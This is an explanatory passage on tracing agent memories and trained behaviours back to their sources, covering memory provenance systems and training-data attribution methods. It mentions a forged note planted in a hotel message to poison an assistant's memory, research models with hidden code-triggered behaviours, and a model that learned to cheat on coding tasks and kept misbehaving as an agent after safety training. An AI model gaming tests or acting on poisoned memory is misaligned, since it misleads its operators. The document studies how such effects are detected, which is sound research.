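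Merging notes causes another problem, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* with a woman called Joanna who mentions her screenwriting in several conversations. An agent with a plain-text memory may count several mentions of one screenplay as several screenplays. Their system, MEMIR, stores the original wording separately from the claims that a model derives from it, and requires every claim to link to at least one passage. In a test on conversations of about 100,000 tokens (word fragments), MEMIR scored 48.3 out of 100 on average, and the next best system scored 40.7. MEMIR did less well than some competitors on questions that combine several facts from shorter conversations. These scores measure the agent's answers, not the accuracy of the links. Software can ensure that every claim has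 a link, but somebody still has to check that the linked passage supports the claim.

Notes also change, as in another of Jin and colleagues' examples, where someone plans a meeting for 3 pm and later moves it to 4 pm. MEMIR keeps both claims and answers with the later one. If a system overwrites the first note, nobody can use its memory to explain why the agent sent an invitation for 3 pm. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, points out that when systems replace an old value, they rarely revisit the summaries and skills derived from it. A memory may then contain both the new value and conclusions drawn from the old one.

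### A forged note

Suppose the Lisbon assistant has three notes about the traveller:

- A: lost money on a room in Porto that could not be cancelled.
- B: asked for a refundable room in Madrid in May.
- C: called off a trip to Rome in June.

A language model condenses notes A, B and C into one rule, "Book refundable rooms for this traveller." The operator then discovers that note A is a forgery that somebody planted in a message from a hotel. The assistant should keep the rule only if B and C are enough to support it.

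| What the memory contains | What follows when A proves forged |
|---|---|
| Three justifications: [A, B], [A, C] and [B, C] | The rule stays, because [B, C] still supports it |
| One justification: [A, B, C] | The rule goes |
| The text of the rule and a list of its sources: A, B, C | The rule needs checking |
| The text of the rule only | Nothing shows that A affected the rule |

The first two rows describe a truth maintenance system. The first row might come from a plan that accepts any two signs of a preference, and the second from a plan that requires three. In both cases the system can determine what to do without new reasoning.

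Although the third row looks like the second, its list of sources shows only that all three notes were in the prompt when the model wrote the rule. The model might have written the same rule from C alone. The only way to find out whether B and C are enough is to derive the rule again without A. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes doing this with summaries in DeLLM, a system for removing information from an assistant's memory. DeLLM would record the messages behind each summary, so that if a user deletes a message, a model can write a new summary from the rest.

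The new version may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to A. *MemShift* (2026) points out that build systems, which recompile only the parts of a program affected by a change, benefit from this approach because rebuilding gives the same result each time. A language model may write a different rule from the same notes on each attempt, so testing whether A made a difference would take several attempts with A and several without it, as with altered replay. One new version from B and C may be enough to repair the memory, as long as someone checks that B and C support it.

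The forgery may have affected B and C too. For example, if the software retrieved A while the model was writing C, the forgery could have changed how the model described the Rome trip. The rule's list of sources doesn't show this, so the operator also needs to know what was in the prompt for each note. DeLLM can record this because it assembles the prompts. But a cautious operator who assumes that C depended on everything in its prompt would have to rewrite C and then everything written with C in the prompt, which could be a large part of the memory.

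### Storing what a conclusion rests on

A list of sources is enough for conclusions with a known structure. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that publish software and remember which items have passed a security check. In one example, a library uses a model signed with a security key, and the library, model and key all pass. Weeks later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked, without naming the library, and then asks the agent to publish the library. The agent finds its note that the library passed. This was true when the agent wrote it, but the library would now fail the check.

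An item passes only if nothing is wrong with the item itself and everything it depends on passes. For an item v that depends on u₁ to uₙ,

pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(uₙ)

where own(v) means that v has no fault of its own and ∧ means "and". A single failure anywhere below v is enough to make it fail, so there is no need to ask whether the remaining support is sufficient. The researchers' system, Tether, stores what each result depends on while that information is still in the conversation. Before the agent reads its memory, Tether follows these links through the whole store and changes any result that has lost its support to "unsettled". The agent then knows to check again.

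In simulated conversations, agents with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that had failed because of something they depended on, and still published 25% when given their entire memory to read. Agents with Tether published 0.3% and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Discarding every stored result after any failure was just as safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

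These results depend on Tether recording the links correctly. The model that writes Tether's memory captured 99.8% of the dependencies when the conversation described them together with the results. When users described the dependencies in a different session, unsafe publications rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Tether also checks again whenever a component has a newer version, even if the old version is fine. This seems sensible for software security, but it would annoy people using an assistant to book hotels.

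PACMI applies truth maintenance to more general memories. If a hotel sells out, PACMI marks the earlier note about available rooms as superseded and follows the links to any recommendation based on that note. It keeps the old text so the agent can still answer questions about the past. In a 300-question test, the agent gave 3 wrong answers with link-following on and 11 with it off, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers supplied the links, so the test doesn't show whether a model can find them in ordinary notes.

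Finding them requires more than looking for related notes. *TRACE* (2026), which also checks whether memories are still valid, gives the example of an assistant that has planned a trip. If the traveller later chats about trains, the plan still stands, but if they change their destination, recommendations for the old one may no longer apply. TRACE therefore has a model suggest possible conflicts and a second step check each one against the original messages.

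### Retrieval and use

Most memory systems could easily log which notes they retrieve for each task. But a retrieved note, like any other text in the prompt, may not have made a difference, and finding out requires an altered replay without the note. A note can also affect a task without being retrieved. If the log doesn't list note A, the forgery may still have affected the booking through the rule derived from it.

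*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) estimates how often a retrieved memory causes a failure, using tasks that an agent solved three times out of three without memory but failed with it. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found the first point where they differed and looked for the cause. It traced 52% of the failures to a memory that the agent had followed and that was either wrong or valid but not applicable to the task. The other failures weren't traced to a memory the agent had followed, so an investigator who blamed whatever was in the retrieval log would often be mistaken. The 52% is only a rough estimate because it relies on a single model's reading of the runs.

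In one failure, the agent followed a wrong rule even though the run it had learned the rule from contradicted it. The study's own system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the run it came from, so the agent can check the evidence before following the lesson. An investigator can use the same link to see whether the agent drew a reasonable conclusion from that run.

### Skills

A skill is a reusable procedure, written as a program, as instructions or as both. *FlowEvo* (2026) describes an agent that stores each skill with the task it came from, the conditions for using it and evidence of when it did harm. The agent can run a skill as a program or give its text to the language model as guidance. When the agent runs the skill, the log shows exactly which steps came from it, but when the model only reads the skill, the log shows no more than it would for a retrieved note. In *SkillEvolver* (2026),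 a system in which one agent writes skills for another, a separate auditor rejects a new skill if the agent could silently bypass it or if the skill contains claims that can't be traced to a recorded run.

Huang and Huang (2025), in *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs*, propose a stricter procedure:

1. The agent logs its runs in full, including tool calls and memory updates.
2. A separate program finds a useful sequence of steps in a successful run and turns it into a candidate skill, with conditions that must hold before and after its use.
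3. A verifier replays the candidate on new tasks and with small changes, and checks the conditions.
4. If the candidate passes, the system adds it to a graph that shows which skills can be combined.

The system keeps the evidence for each decision, including the tool inputs and outputs, test results, verifier version and file fingerprints. Someone else can then repeat the tests, or rerun them when the underlying model changes. Huang and Huang provide a small prototype, but its tools always give the same output for the same input, which makes replay much easier than it would be with a live hotel database.

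This evidence explains why the system accepted a skill, but it doesn't show that the skill caused a later success, since the agent might have solved the task without it. It also can't guarantee that a series of accepted changes will improve the skill. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026), an agent that operates desktop programs kept every version of its skills along with provenance records. In every observed run, it scored higher on average than an agent without skills, although differences at the start of the runs make it hard to say how much the skills contributed. The records also showed that the agent sometimes revised a skill repeatedly and still couldn't solve the task it had created the skill for.

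An investigator needs the version of a skill that the agent used at the time, as with the beer robot's rules. *Skill-V* (2026) therefore records the version of each skill and of the tests that define when it applies. A skill with fixed text, a version number and explicit conditions is much like a plan in a BDI agent's library, as long as the software carries it out as written.

### Append-only logs and deletion

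An agent that can edit its memory could also edit the evidence of what that memory used to contain. Ding and colleagues describe several designs that prevent this. One, MemLineage, stores the links between memories in a graph and keeps a log with fingerprints that reveal any later change. It also refuses actions that trace back to an untrusted outside source, which might have stopped the forged note from affecting a booking. Another design uses an append-only ledger, where the system can add entries but not remove them.

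Such a ledger conflicts with a user's right to have information deleted, and Ding and colleagues found no design that reconciles the two. Even ordinary memory systems often fail to delete information completely. *Forget the Lineage* reports that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a widely used memory system, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), which tests what agents can still recover after a deletion, shows that removing an original record can leave its contents in a summary. A system with a complete record of what it derived from the original can delete the derived items too, but this is an ideal case in the benchmark because its designers built the links in.

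Correcting or deleting a memory also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 with any kind of rollback. Some of those 27 cover systems that can restore only the agent's own memory. If the Lisbon assistant has already booked a refundable room because of the forged note, withdrawing the rule doesn't cancel the booking, so someone has to contact the hotel.

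## Can changed behaviour be traced to the training data behind it?

An operator who adjusts the Lisbon assistant's parameters each night has no notes to check when it starts to favour refundable rooms. The operator might ask about the model's lineage, which is the data, code, order of examples, random seeds and starting checkpoint that produced it. Or they might ask about attribution, which is how much each of those data matters for this behaviour. With good records, the operator can answer the first question completely and may still be unable to answer the second, because a full lineage includes every rating, whether or not it affected the behaviour.

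### What a lineage record must hold

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe training in a form that makes it easy to see what a record needs. Each step turns the current state of the training into the next one:

sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, gₜ)

Here gₜ is the combined gradient of the examples in that step's batch. (The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. Its gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased.) The function hₜ is the optimiser, the rule that uses the gradient to change the parameters. To repeat the training, somebody needs everything that goes into these terms:

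- the state at the start;
- the examples as the training program received them, after any cleaning or shortening;
- the batches and their order;
- the code and settings, such as the size of each step;
- any random numbers used during training, or the seed that generates them;
- the software versions and the type and number of chips.

The state is easy to get wrong because it often includes more than the parameters. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also keeps two running averages for each parameter, which affect how far that parameter moves next. Suppose the operator saves only the parameters on Monday night, and training continues on Tuesday with Monday's averages. Anyone who later repeats Tuesday's training from the saved file will have to start the averages from zero and will get a different model.

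Nightly training also turns the lineage into a chain. Friday's model depends on Thursday's, which depends on Wednesday's. If the operator loses Wednesday's ratings, nobody can repeat the whole chain, but Friday's training can still be repeated from a checkpoint saved on Thursday.

### Why a rerun can give a different model

Even with all of this, a rerun may not produce the same parameters. Training programs usually divide a batch among several chips. If eight chips share a batch of 64 examples, each chip adds up the gradients of eight examples, and the program then combines the eight totals. With four chips, each adds up the gradients of 16. Because of rounding, the different grouping can change the last digits of the sum. The same kind of rounding can make a language model's replies vary between runs. Some routines on graphics chips also add numbers in whatever order they become ready,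 so results can differ between runs even on the same machine.

The difference may then grow, because each step calculates its gradients from the parameters the previous step produced. If an agent chooses its own experiences, the difference can also change its training data. Suppose an agent calculates an option's value as 0.6000000000000001 on one machine and 0.6 on another, and the only alternative is worth exactly 0.6. The option ranks first on one machine but ties with the alternative on the other, so the agent may choose differently.

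Operators can avoid much of this by keeping the hardware and software the same and using routines that always add numbers in the same order, though these are usually slower. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source attribution library that includes a deterministic training program.

If an exact rerun is impossible, the operator can train several models from the same record and see how they behave on average. This tells them about the training procedure, but not about the one model that booked the room. Ilyas and Engstrom express the problem by splitting the average error of a prediction into two parts:

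E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

Here f is a measurement of a retrained model, such as its loss on a test example, and f̂ is the predicted value of f. A better attribution method can reduce the first part. The second part comes from randomness in training, so examining the data cannot explain it. If the operator fixes all the randomness, the second part is zero, and it makes sense to ask how a single rating affected this particular model.

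### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct way to answer that question is to remove the rating, train again and compare the two models. This is the but-for test applied to training data, and researchers check faster methods against its results.

Suppose an assistant learns only how much extra to pay for free cancellation. Five travellers say they would pay 10, 15, 20, 25 and 50 euros, and training sets the amount to the average, 24. The refundable room in Lisbon costs 20 euros more than the other one, so the assistant books the refundable one. We can retrain this assistant five times, leaving out a different answer each time. The last column gives an estimate that doesn't require retraining.

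| Answer removed | Number learned after retraining | Room booked | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.50 | Refundable | 26.8 |
| 15 | 26.25 | Refundable | 25.8 |
| 20 | 25.00 | Refundable | 24.8 |
| 25 | 23.75 | Refundable | 23.8 |
| 50 | 17.50 | Cheaper | 18.8 |

Only the traveller who would pay 50 euros was a but-for cause of the booking. The others affected the number, but not enough to change the choice.

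With 10,000 examples, the same test would take 10,000 retrainings, or more if training is random and each retraining has to be repeated. It would still not detect examples that matter only in combination. The Shapley value accounts for combinations by averaging an example's effect over all possible sets of the others, but Quirke and colleagues point out that this takes 2ⁿ retrainings for n examples.

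### Influence functions

The estimates in the table come from an influence function, a tool that statisticians developed decades ago and that Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017. It estimates how removing a training example z would change the loss on a test example:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, and n is the number of training examples. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the training loss, ∇L(z), describes how z pulled on the parameters. H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes as each parameter changes. Multiplying by its inverse converts the pull into how far the parameters would move if z were removed from the training data. The gradient of the test loss then converts this movement into a change in the behaviour we care about.

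For the simple assistant, we care about the learned number itself, so the first gradient is 1. If the loss is half the squared difference between the number and a traveller's answer, H is also 1. The gradient for the traveller who answered 50 is 24 − 50 = −26, and dividing by five gives a change of −5.2, from 24 to 18.8. The true result is 17.5. The estimate falls short because the formula calculates the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight, then scales that effect up to full removal. With thousands of examples, the error would be tiny.

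The formula assumes that training has found the parameters with the lowest possible loss, that there is only one such set of parameters, and that removing an example wouldn't change the other examples. The first two assumptions hold for simple models such as linear regression but usually fail for deep networks. The size of the Hessian is also a practical problem, since a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. EK-FAC and TrackStar, two methods for large networks, therefore approximate it, and TrackStar also compresses the gradients.

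Influence functions of this kind use a single checkpoint, so they ignore the order of the training data. They give two identical ratings the same score even if the assistant learned from one in March and the other last night. But order can matter a great deal, as it did for the agent that learned from three rewards.

### Methods that follow the training path

TracIn, a simpler method, multiplies an example's gradient by the gradient of the target behaviour and by the step size each time the example appears in a training batch, then adds up the results. This measures the example's immediate push towards or away from the behaviour. It leaves out the effect of later steps, which may strengthen or undo that push.

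MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, does take account of them. It gives each example a weight, where 1 means that the example is in the training data and 0 means that it isn't. It then calculates how fast a measurement of the final model would change if each weight changed slightly. To do this, it works backwards through the run:

1. It starts with the trained model and calculates how the measurement depends on the final state.
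2. It goes back one step and calculates how much each example in that batch contributed to the measurement through that step.
3. It calculates how the measurement depends on the state before the step.
4. It repeats this until it reaches the start, then adds up each example's contributions.

The calculation needs the state at every step, which would take a great deal of storage. MAGIC uses the REPLAY algorithm, which saves some of the states and recomputes the others as needed. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applied this kind of calculation to models with up to two billion parameters. SOURCE requires less computation because it divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each.

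MAGIC's result is exact for very small changes in the weight given to a training example. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, it adds up their individual effects. This works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a small and steady effect. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, and finding a version that is can take some work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often avoid this problem by training normally for a few hundred steps and starting the analysis from there, but the analysis then can't attribute anything to the data from those first steps.

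### Checking the estimates

Removing one example from a large data set usually changes a model too little to measure reliably, so researchers test attribution methods on groups. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, for example by removing a different 1% each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its loss on a test example.
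3. Use the attribution scores to predict each of these losses.
4. Rank the models by predicted loss and by actual loss, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A score of 1 means the method put the models in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means its predictions were no better than chance. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the data. MAGIC scored 0.96 for a small image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance.

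Quirke and colleagues wrote their own version of MAGIC and compared it with three other methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. The scores are averages over 50 test examples.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | One checkpoint | 0.257 |
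| TrackStar | One checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

The gap is large enough that MAGIC is the better choice for anyone who needs to know what a particular training run did and has the resources to use it. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because MAGIC predicts a single model with all randomness fixed, while most earlier methods were designed to predict the average over many runs. Random variation between retrained models can also lower a method's score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the LDS in terms of the average retrained model and derives a correction for the remaining noise.

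A high LDS also shows only that a method can predict the effect of removing random groups, but an investigator usually wants to test a group they suspect. Quirke and colleagues tried this with a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on text about biological hazards. They used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the model's performance on a biosecurity test, then trained again without them. The model's loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% of tokens at random. This shows that MAGIC found text that affected the model's performance, but not that it ranked every token correctly.

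Some behaviours, such as an assistant becoming pushy, are harder to express as a loss because there is no correct answer to compare with. Bergson has a language model score several of the assistant's responses for the behaviour. It then combines the scores into a loss and traces that loss to the training data. Quirke and colleagues report that Jaburi and others used this approach in 2025 to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly more generally. Removing the data they identified reduced the misalignment at least as much as removing the data that a leading classifier had labelled harmful.

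Researchers can also plant facts in the training data and test whether a method retrieves the examples that support them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant examples and distractors make methods perform worse. Redundancy also makes the test harder to interpret. If fifty documents state the same fact, each supports the model's answer, but removing any one of them may not change that answer. A method could fail to retrieve one of these documents and still be right about the effect of removing it.

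### When the agent generates its own data

These methods suit an agent that learns from a fixed set of examples. In *GUILD* (2026), for instance, an agent learns by imitating recorded demonstrations, and MAGIC estimates how changing each demonstration's weight would affect the agent's performance in a target setting.

The nightly assistant is different because its bookings affect which ratings it receives. MAGIC keeps the later ratings as recorded, so it can't determine which ones the assistant would have received if an early rating had been missing.

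*A Snapshot of Influence* avoids the problem by analysing one round of training at a time. The data for each round are fixed because the agent collects them before training on them. The method uses a version of TracIn to score each experience by its effect on a particular action or on the agent's overall reward.

In one experiment, researchers tracked which experiences most influenced a simulated driver as it learned to slow down behind another car. At first, these were experiences in which slowing down had turned out well or another action had turned out badly, regardless of traffic. Later, they were mostly experiences of following another car. Once the behaviour was well established, the influence scores were close to zero and mostly noise. An investigator who analysed only the last round of training could therefore miss the experiences from which the agent learned to slow down.

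The researchers also found that the most harmful experiences tended to be those where the agent had misjudged how good its action was. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, for example, it had often rated bad moves as good. Removing harmful experiences from each round before training let the agents match standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, depending on the task. When the researchers trained a language model to produce less toxic text, the same filtering cut the total running time to about a quarter.

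Removing experiences at random did worse than standard training, so the scores contain useful information. But filtering can work even when individual scores are wrong, as long as the removed experiences are worse on the whole than the rest. The researchers also say that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning.

Liu and colleagues' RL-IF method separates an experience's effect on later updates from its effect on later data. It aims to estimate what the final policy would have been if one use of an experience had been removed and the agent had gone on to collect its own data. They tested it thoroughly on the two simulated robots, retraining 32 times without each of 100 random groups of 4,096 experiences. RL-IF's scores were low, at about 0.2, but TracIn's were lower, at 0.055 for one robot and 0.138 for the other.

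Accounting for changes in later data made almost no difference on those robots, but it may matter more in the frozen-lake game, where Liu and colleagues tested the removal of single experiences. RL-IF's estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual effects when they included changes in later data and 0.46 when they didn't. The second figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.16, but a larger difference than on the robots is plausible. The agent in this game learned in larger steps, so one experience could change its next choices more.

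Some agents store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents PIToD, a method for estimating how such an agent would behave without a given experience. PIToD assigns each experience a random half of the agent's parameters, and the agent uses only that half when learning from that experience. Running the agent with the other half gives the estimate without retraining. For a simulated humanoid, the estimates took about a day, whereas the researchers calculated that leave-one-out retraining would have taken about 462 days.

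Tests of PIToD checked whether learning from an experience had improved the agent's predictions about that experience. The estimated effect had the right sign more than 90% of the time. For the agent's choice of actions, the figure ranged from just over 70% to over 90%, depending on the robot. This is a fairly easy test, because guessing would have been right half the time. It also doesn't show whether PIToD can predict an experience's effect on a different situation. The half of the parameters that wasn't trained on an experience still learned from later ones that the agent might never have had without it. Developers must build PIToD in before training starts, so it can't explain an agent trained in the usual way.

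### Reinforcement learning in language models

Finding out which attempts taught a language model a new behaviour is harder still. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) called it an open question how to use influence functions to choose data when a model learns from automatically checked answers. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses attribution to filter out attempts in which a model may have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, since rewarding the final answer alone would encourage that reasoning too.

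In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether such methods find the real source of a behaviour. He planted a behaviour with a known cause while training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, then looked for the training steps and attempts that had taught it. He compared the attribution methods with a control that ranked training steps only by gradient size and ignored the behaviour. The control identified the right steps 4.2 to 4.5 times as often as chance. In two of three training runs, it did at least as well as the best method that took the behaviour into account.

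A method can therefore seem to trace a behaviour when it has only found the steps at which the model changed most. At checkpoints where the model had fully learned the behaviour, the fluency of an attempt was also at least as good a guide as any gradient method. After Nautiyal controlled for fluency, the results for individual attempts varied between training runs, and even between sets of text generated by the same model. His study covers three runs of one small model, so it can't rule out that attribution works better elsewhere. But it is a good reason to distrust any result from a single run without such controls.

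### Matching text with OLMoTrace

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a language model's output to its training data by searching trillions of tokens. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) explains that OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of the output that also appear word for word in the training data, and ranks the documents that contain them. An index of the data makes the search fast.

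A match shows that the text was in the training data, which helps in checking whether the model copied something. It doesn't show that the model would have written anything different without that document. If the Lisbon assistant writes "free cancellation until 6 pm", OLMoTrace might find the phrase on hundreds of hotel pages, and removing any one of them would probably make no difference. The ratings that made the assistant prefer refundable rooms might not contain the phrase. Quirke and colleagues note that people typically can't predict the influence of training data from its wording or even its meaning.

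Exact matching can also miss the source of copied text. If a model copies code but renames the variables, each new name interrupts the match. In preliminary tests on code with renamed variables, OLMoTrace did better than another method on passages of seven tokens, which often contained no renamed variable. On passages of more than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source highly was 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than the other method's.

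### Cost, joint effects and closed data

Ilyas and Engstrom say that MAGIC, the most accurate attribution method, needs three to five times the model's training time to explain each behaviour. This was only 15 minutes for their image classifier, but it would be three to five months for a model that took a month to train. TRAK and EK-FAC, the older methods in their comparison, took longer than MAGIC to explain a single behaviour, but their running time hardly rises as the number of behaviours grows.

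*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to answer many questions. A backward pass through the training can analyse a weighted mixture of questions as easily as one question, and it returns the same mixture of their scores. The paper's methods choose the mixtures carefully so that they can estimate all the scores from fewer passes. They beat the available alternatives on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The amount of computation may not be a serious objection for the nightly assistant anyway, because one night's training is short.

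A more basic problem is that groups of training data can have joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which a model shows a behaviour only if its training included at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. The behaviour remains if any single group is removed. Removing groups 1 and 2 eliminates it, but removing groups 1 and 3 does not. Since all four groups play equivalent roles, a fair method must give them equal scores. Any two groups then have the same total, so a method that adds up individual scores cannot distinguish the pair whose removal eliminates the behaviour from the pair whose removal does not.

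MAGIC adds up scores in this way, and its predictions got worse as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. For the agent with three rewards, each experience would score 0.125, so MAGIC would predict that removing all three leaves an estimate of 0.5 for left, when the true value is 0. Methods that directly predict the effect of a whole group can do better. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* reports that such methods preserved joint effects better in its retraining experiments, although its results for twelve groups of data come from only two training seeds. An investigator can also use individual scores to find a suspicious group, then check it by retraining without that group.

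All of this requires access to the training. Quirke and colleagues point out that the developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final checkpoint, so outsiders can use path-based methods only for fine-tuning they do themselves. An operator who reaches a model only through a provider's website can't calculate gradients at all. The operator of the nightly assistant has the ratings and can save the checkpoints, but can explain only what changed after they received the model. Before searching the ratings, they should give the original model the same request and the same two offers several times. If it usually books the 140-euro room too, the preference probably came from data the operator has never seen.

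## Can the effect of an experience on an agent's internal knowledge be recorded?

Attribution starts from an observed behaviour and looks for the training data behind it. The operator of the nightly assistant might want a record that runs the other way, from an experience to its effect on the assistant. When a traveller gives a booking a poor rating, the recorder logs that the rating arrived. After that night's training, could it also record what the assistant learned, such as "now knows that this hotel is noisy" or "now tends to book refundable rooms"?

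The effect of an experience could be recorded for the simple agent that learned from three rewards. After the first reward, the recorder would write "the estimate for left rose from 0 to 0.5". The estimate is a separate, named number that anyone can read and that the agent uses to choose. A neural network has no such number for refundable rooms.

### What the record would need

A claim that an agent now knows K, or now tends to do K, has three requirements:

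- **A unit of knowledge.** K has to be distinct enough to name, and to recognise again in a later version of the agent.
- **A way to read it.** Some procedure has to find K when the agent has it, and not find it when the agent doesn't.
- **Evidence of use.** The agent's actions have to depend on K, because a network can hold information that plays no part in what it does.

A message between two components meets all three conditions. The software marks where the message begins and ends, a wrapper copies it, and the receiving component takes it as input. A belief in a BDI program also meets them.

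The unit is hard to settle for a trained model. Suppose the Lisbon assistant starts to choose the 140-euro room after some weeks of training. It may have learned to prefer refundable rooms, the more expensive of two rooms, or hotels with longer descriptions. Any of these would explain the booking. The operator can distinguish the first two explanations by offering a refundable room that is the cheaper of the two, but some other description of what the assistant learned will always fit every test so far.

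### The parameter difference

The operator can record one effect of training exactly. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the parameters of a fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model that has had some further training, as

θ = θ₀ + τ

where θ₀ stands for the parameters before the training and τ for the change. If the operator subtracts Monday's checkpoint from Tuesday's, the result is τ for that night. It leaves nothing out, since adding it to Monday's parameters gives Tuesday's assistant.

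But nobody can read τ, which for a model with seven billion parameters is a list of seven billion numbers. Ancona and colleagues, whose logger writes out a BDI agent's beliefs and plans, describe the state of a language model as "extremely complex and not inspectable".

Even the size of the change in a network's parameters is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose one part of a network multiplies its input by 2 and the next part multiplies the result by 3. If training changes these numbers to 1 and 6, both parameters have changed a lot, but the network still multiplies its input by 6. If training only changes the 3 to 3.5, the parameters have changed much less, but the network now multiplies its input by 7.

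A night's difference also combines the effects of all that night's ratings. To isolate one of them, the operator would need leave-one-out retraining.

### Testing behaviour before and after

A simpler approach is to give the same prompts to both checkpoints and compare the answers. The operator might find that Monday's assistant chose the refundable room in 61 of 200 tests and Tuesday's in 118. This result is easy to record and doesn't require knowing how the network represents cancellation, but it covers only the situations the operator tested.

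Suppose a night's training changes the assistant's behaviour on 1 in 1,000 kinds of prompt. The chance that 500 randomly chosen prompts all miss the change is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, about 61%. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the operator would need about 3,000 prompts. This assumes one answer is enough to reveal the change. If the assistant's answers vary from run to run, the operator would need to run each prompt several times with each checkpoint.

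In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) built models with hidden behaviours that are about this rare. One model brings up basketball only if the user's message begins with a code whose first three digits are 432. Even an investigator who knew the format but not the digits would trigger the behaviour with only one random code in 1,000. That investigator could try all 1,000 prefixes, but the operator of an ordinary assistant has no such list of the kinds of prompt that might matter.

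The researchers asked each of 100 such models 20 random questions and had another language model guess the hidden topic from the answers. The guesses for versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 1.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. The guesses were much better when the researchers added the right code to each question.

Choosing the prompts intelligently helps somewhat. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that had each been given extra training on something narrow, such as false facts about baking or bad medical advice. For each model, they let an AI agent based on GPT-5 send up to 50 prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned version, and asked it to work out what the training had been about. The agent identified at least the broad topic for 39% of the models, but gave a detailed and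 mostly correct description for only 1%.

### Effects that nobody thinks to test

Training on one subject often changes a model's answers on others. An operator who knows what an experience was about will naturally test that subject, and can therefore miss much of what changed.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, taught language models 1,320 short texts, one at a time, and tested the models before and after each text. According to one text, people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model generated the statement that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion", and also used the word for sand and human skin. A record that the model now associates joy with vermilion would have been true but would have omitted the changes in its descriptions of water, sand and skin.

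The researchers call this effect priming, and measure it as

priming = average over test prompts of (probability of the word after learning ÷ probability before)

If the probability that the model gives "vermilion" as the colour of sand rises from 0.01% to 1%, that prompt contributes 100 to the average.

Priming was partly predictable. It was strongest when the model had given a text's key word a low probability at that point in the text, and there was very little priming when that probability was above about 1 in 1,000. This held for three families of models. Priming was also much weaker across themes, so a text about a colour had less effect on questions about countries or jobs. An operator could use both findings to decide which new data need wider testing. However, the experiment repeated each text many times, giving it one of the eight places in a training batch for 20 to 40 batches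 in a row. The effect of a single rating that the assistant learns from once would probably spread less.

Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour beyond the subject of the training, is harder to anticipate. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. Turner and colleagues reproduced it with different data, training smaller open models on bad medical advice, advice about extreme sports, or risky financial advice. In a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. Safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent, so an operator who tested only conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone.

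One explanation is that the bad examples change which character the model plays, instead of teaching it many separate bad habits. Minder and colleagues cite 2025 research by Wang and others, which found internal features for such characters that can control emergent misalignment. If this is right, a record of the effect should mention the character, but a file of financial advice alone gives a recorder no reason to look for one.

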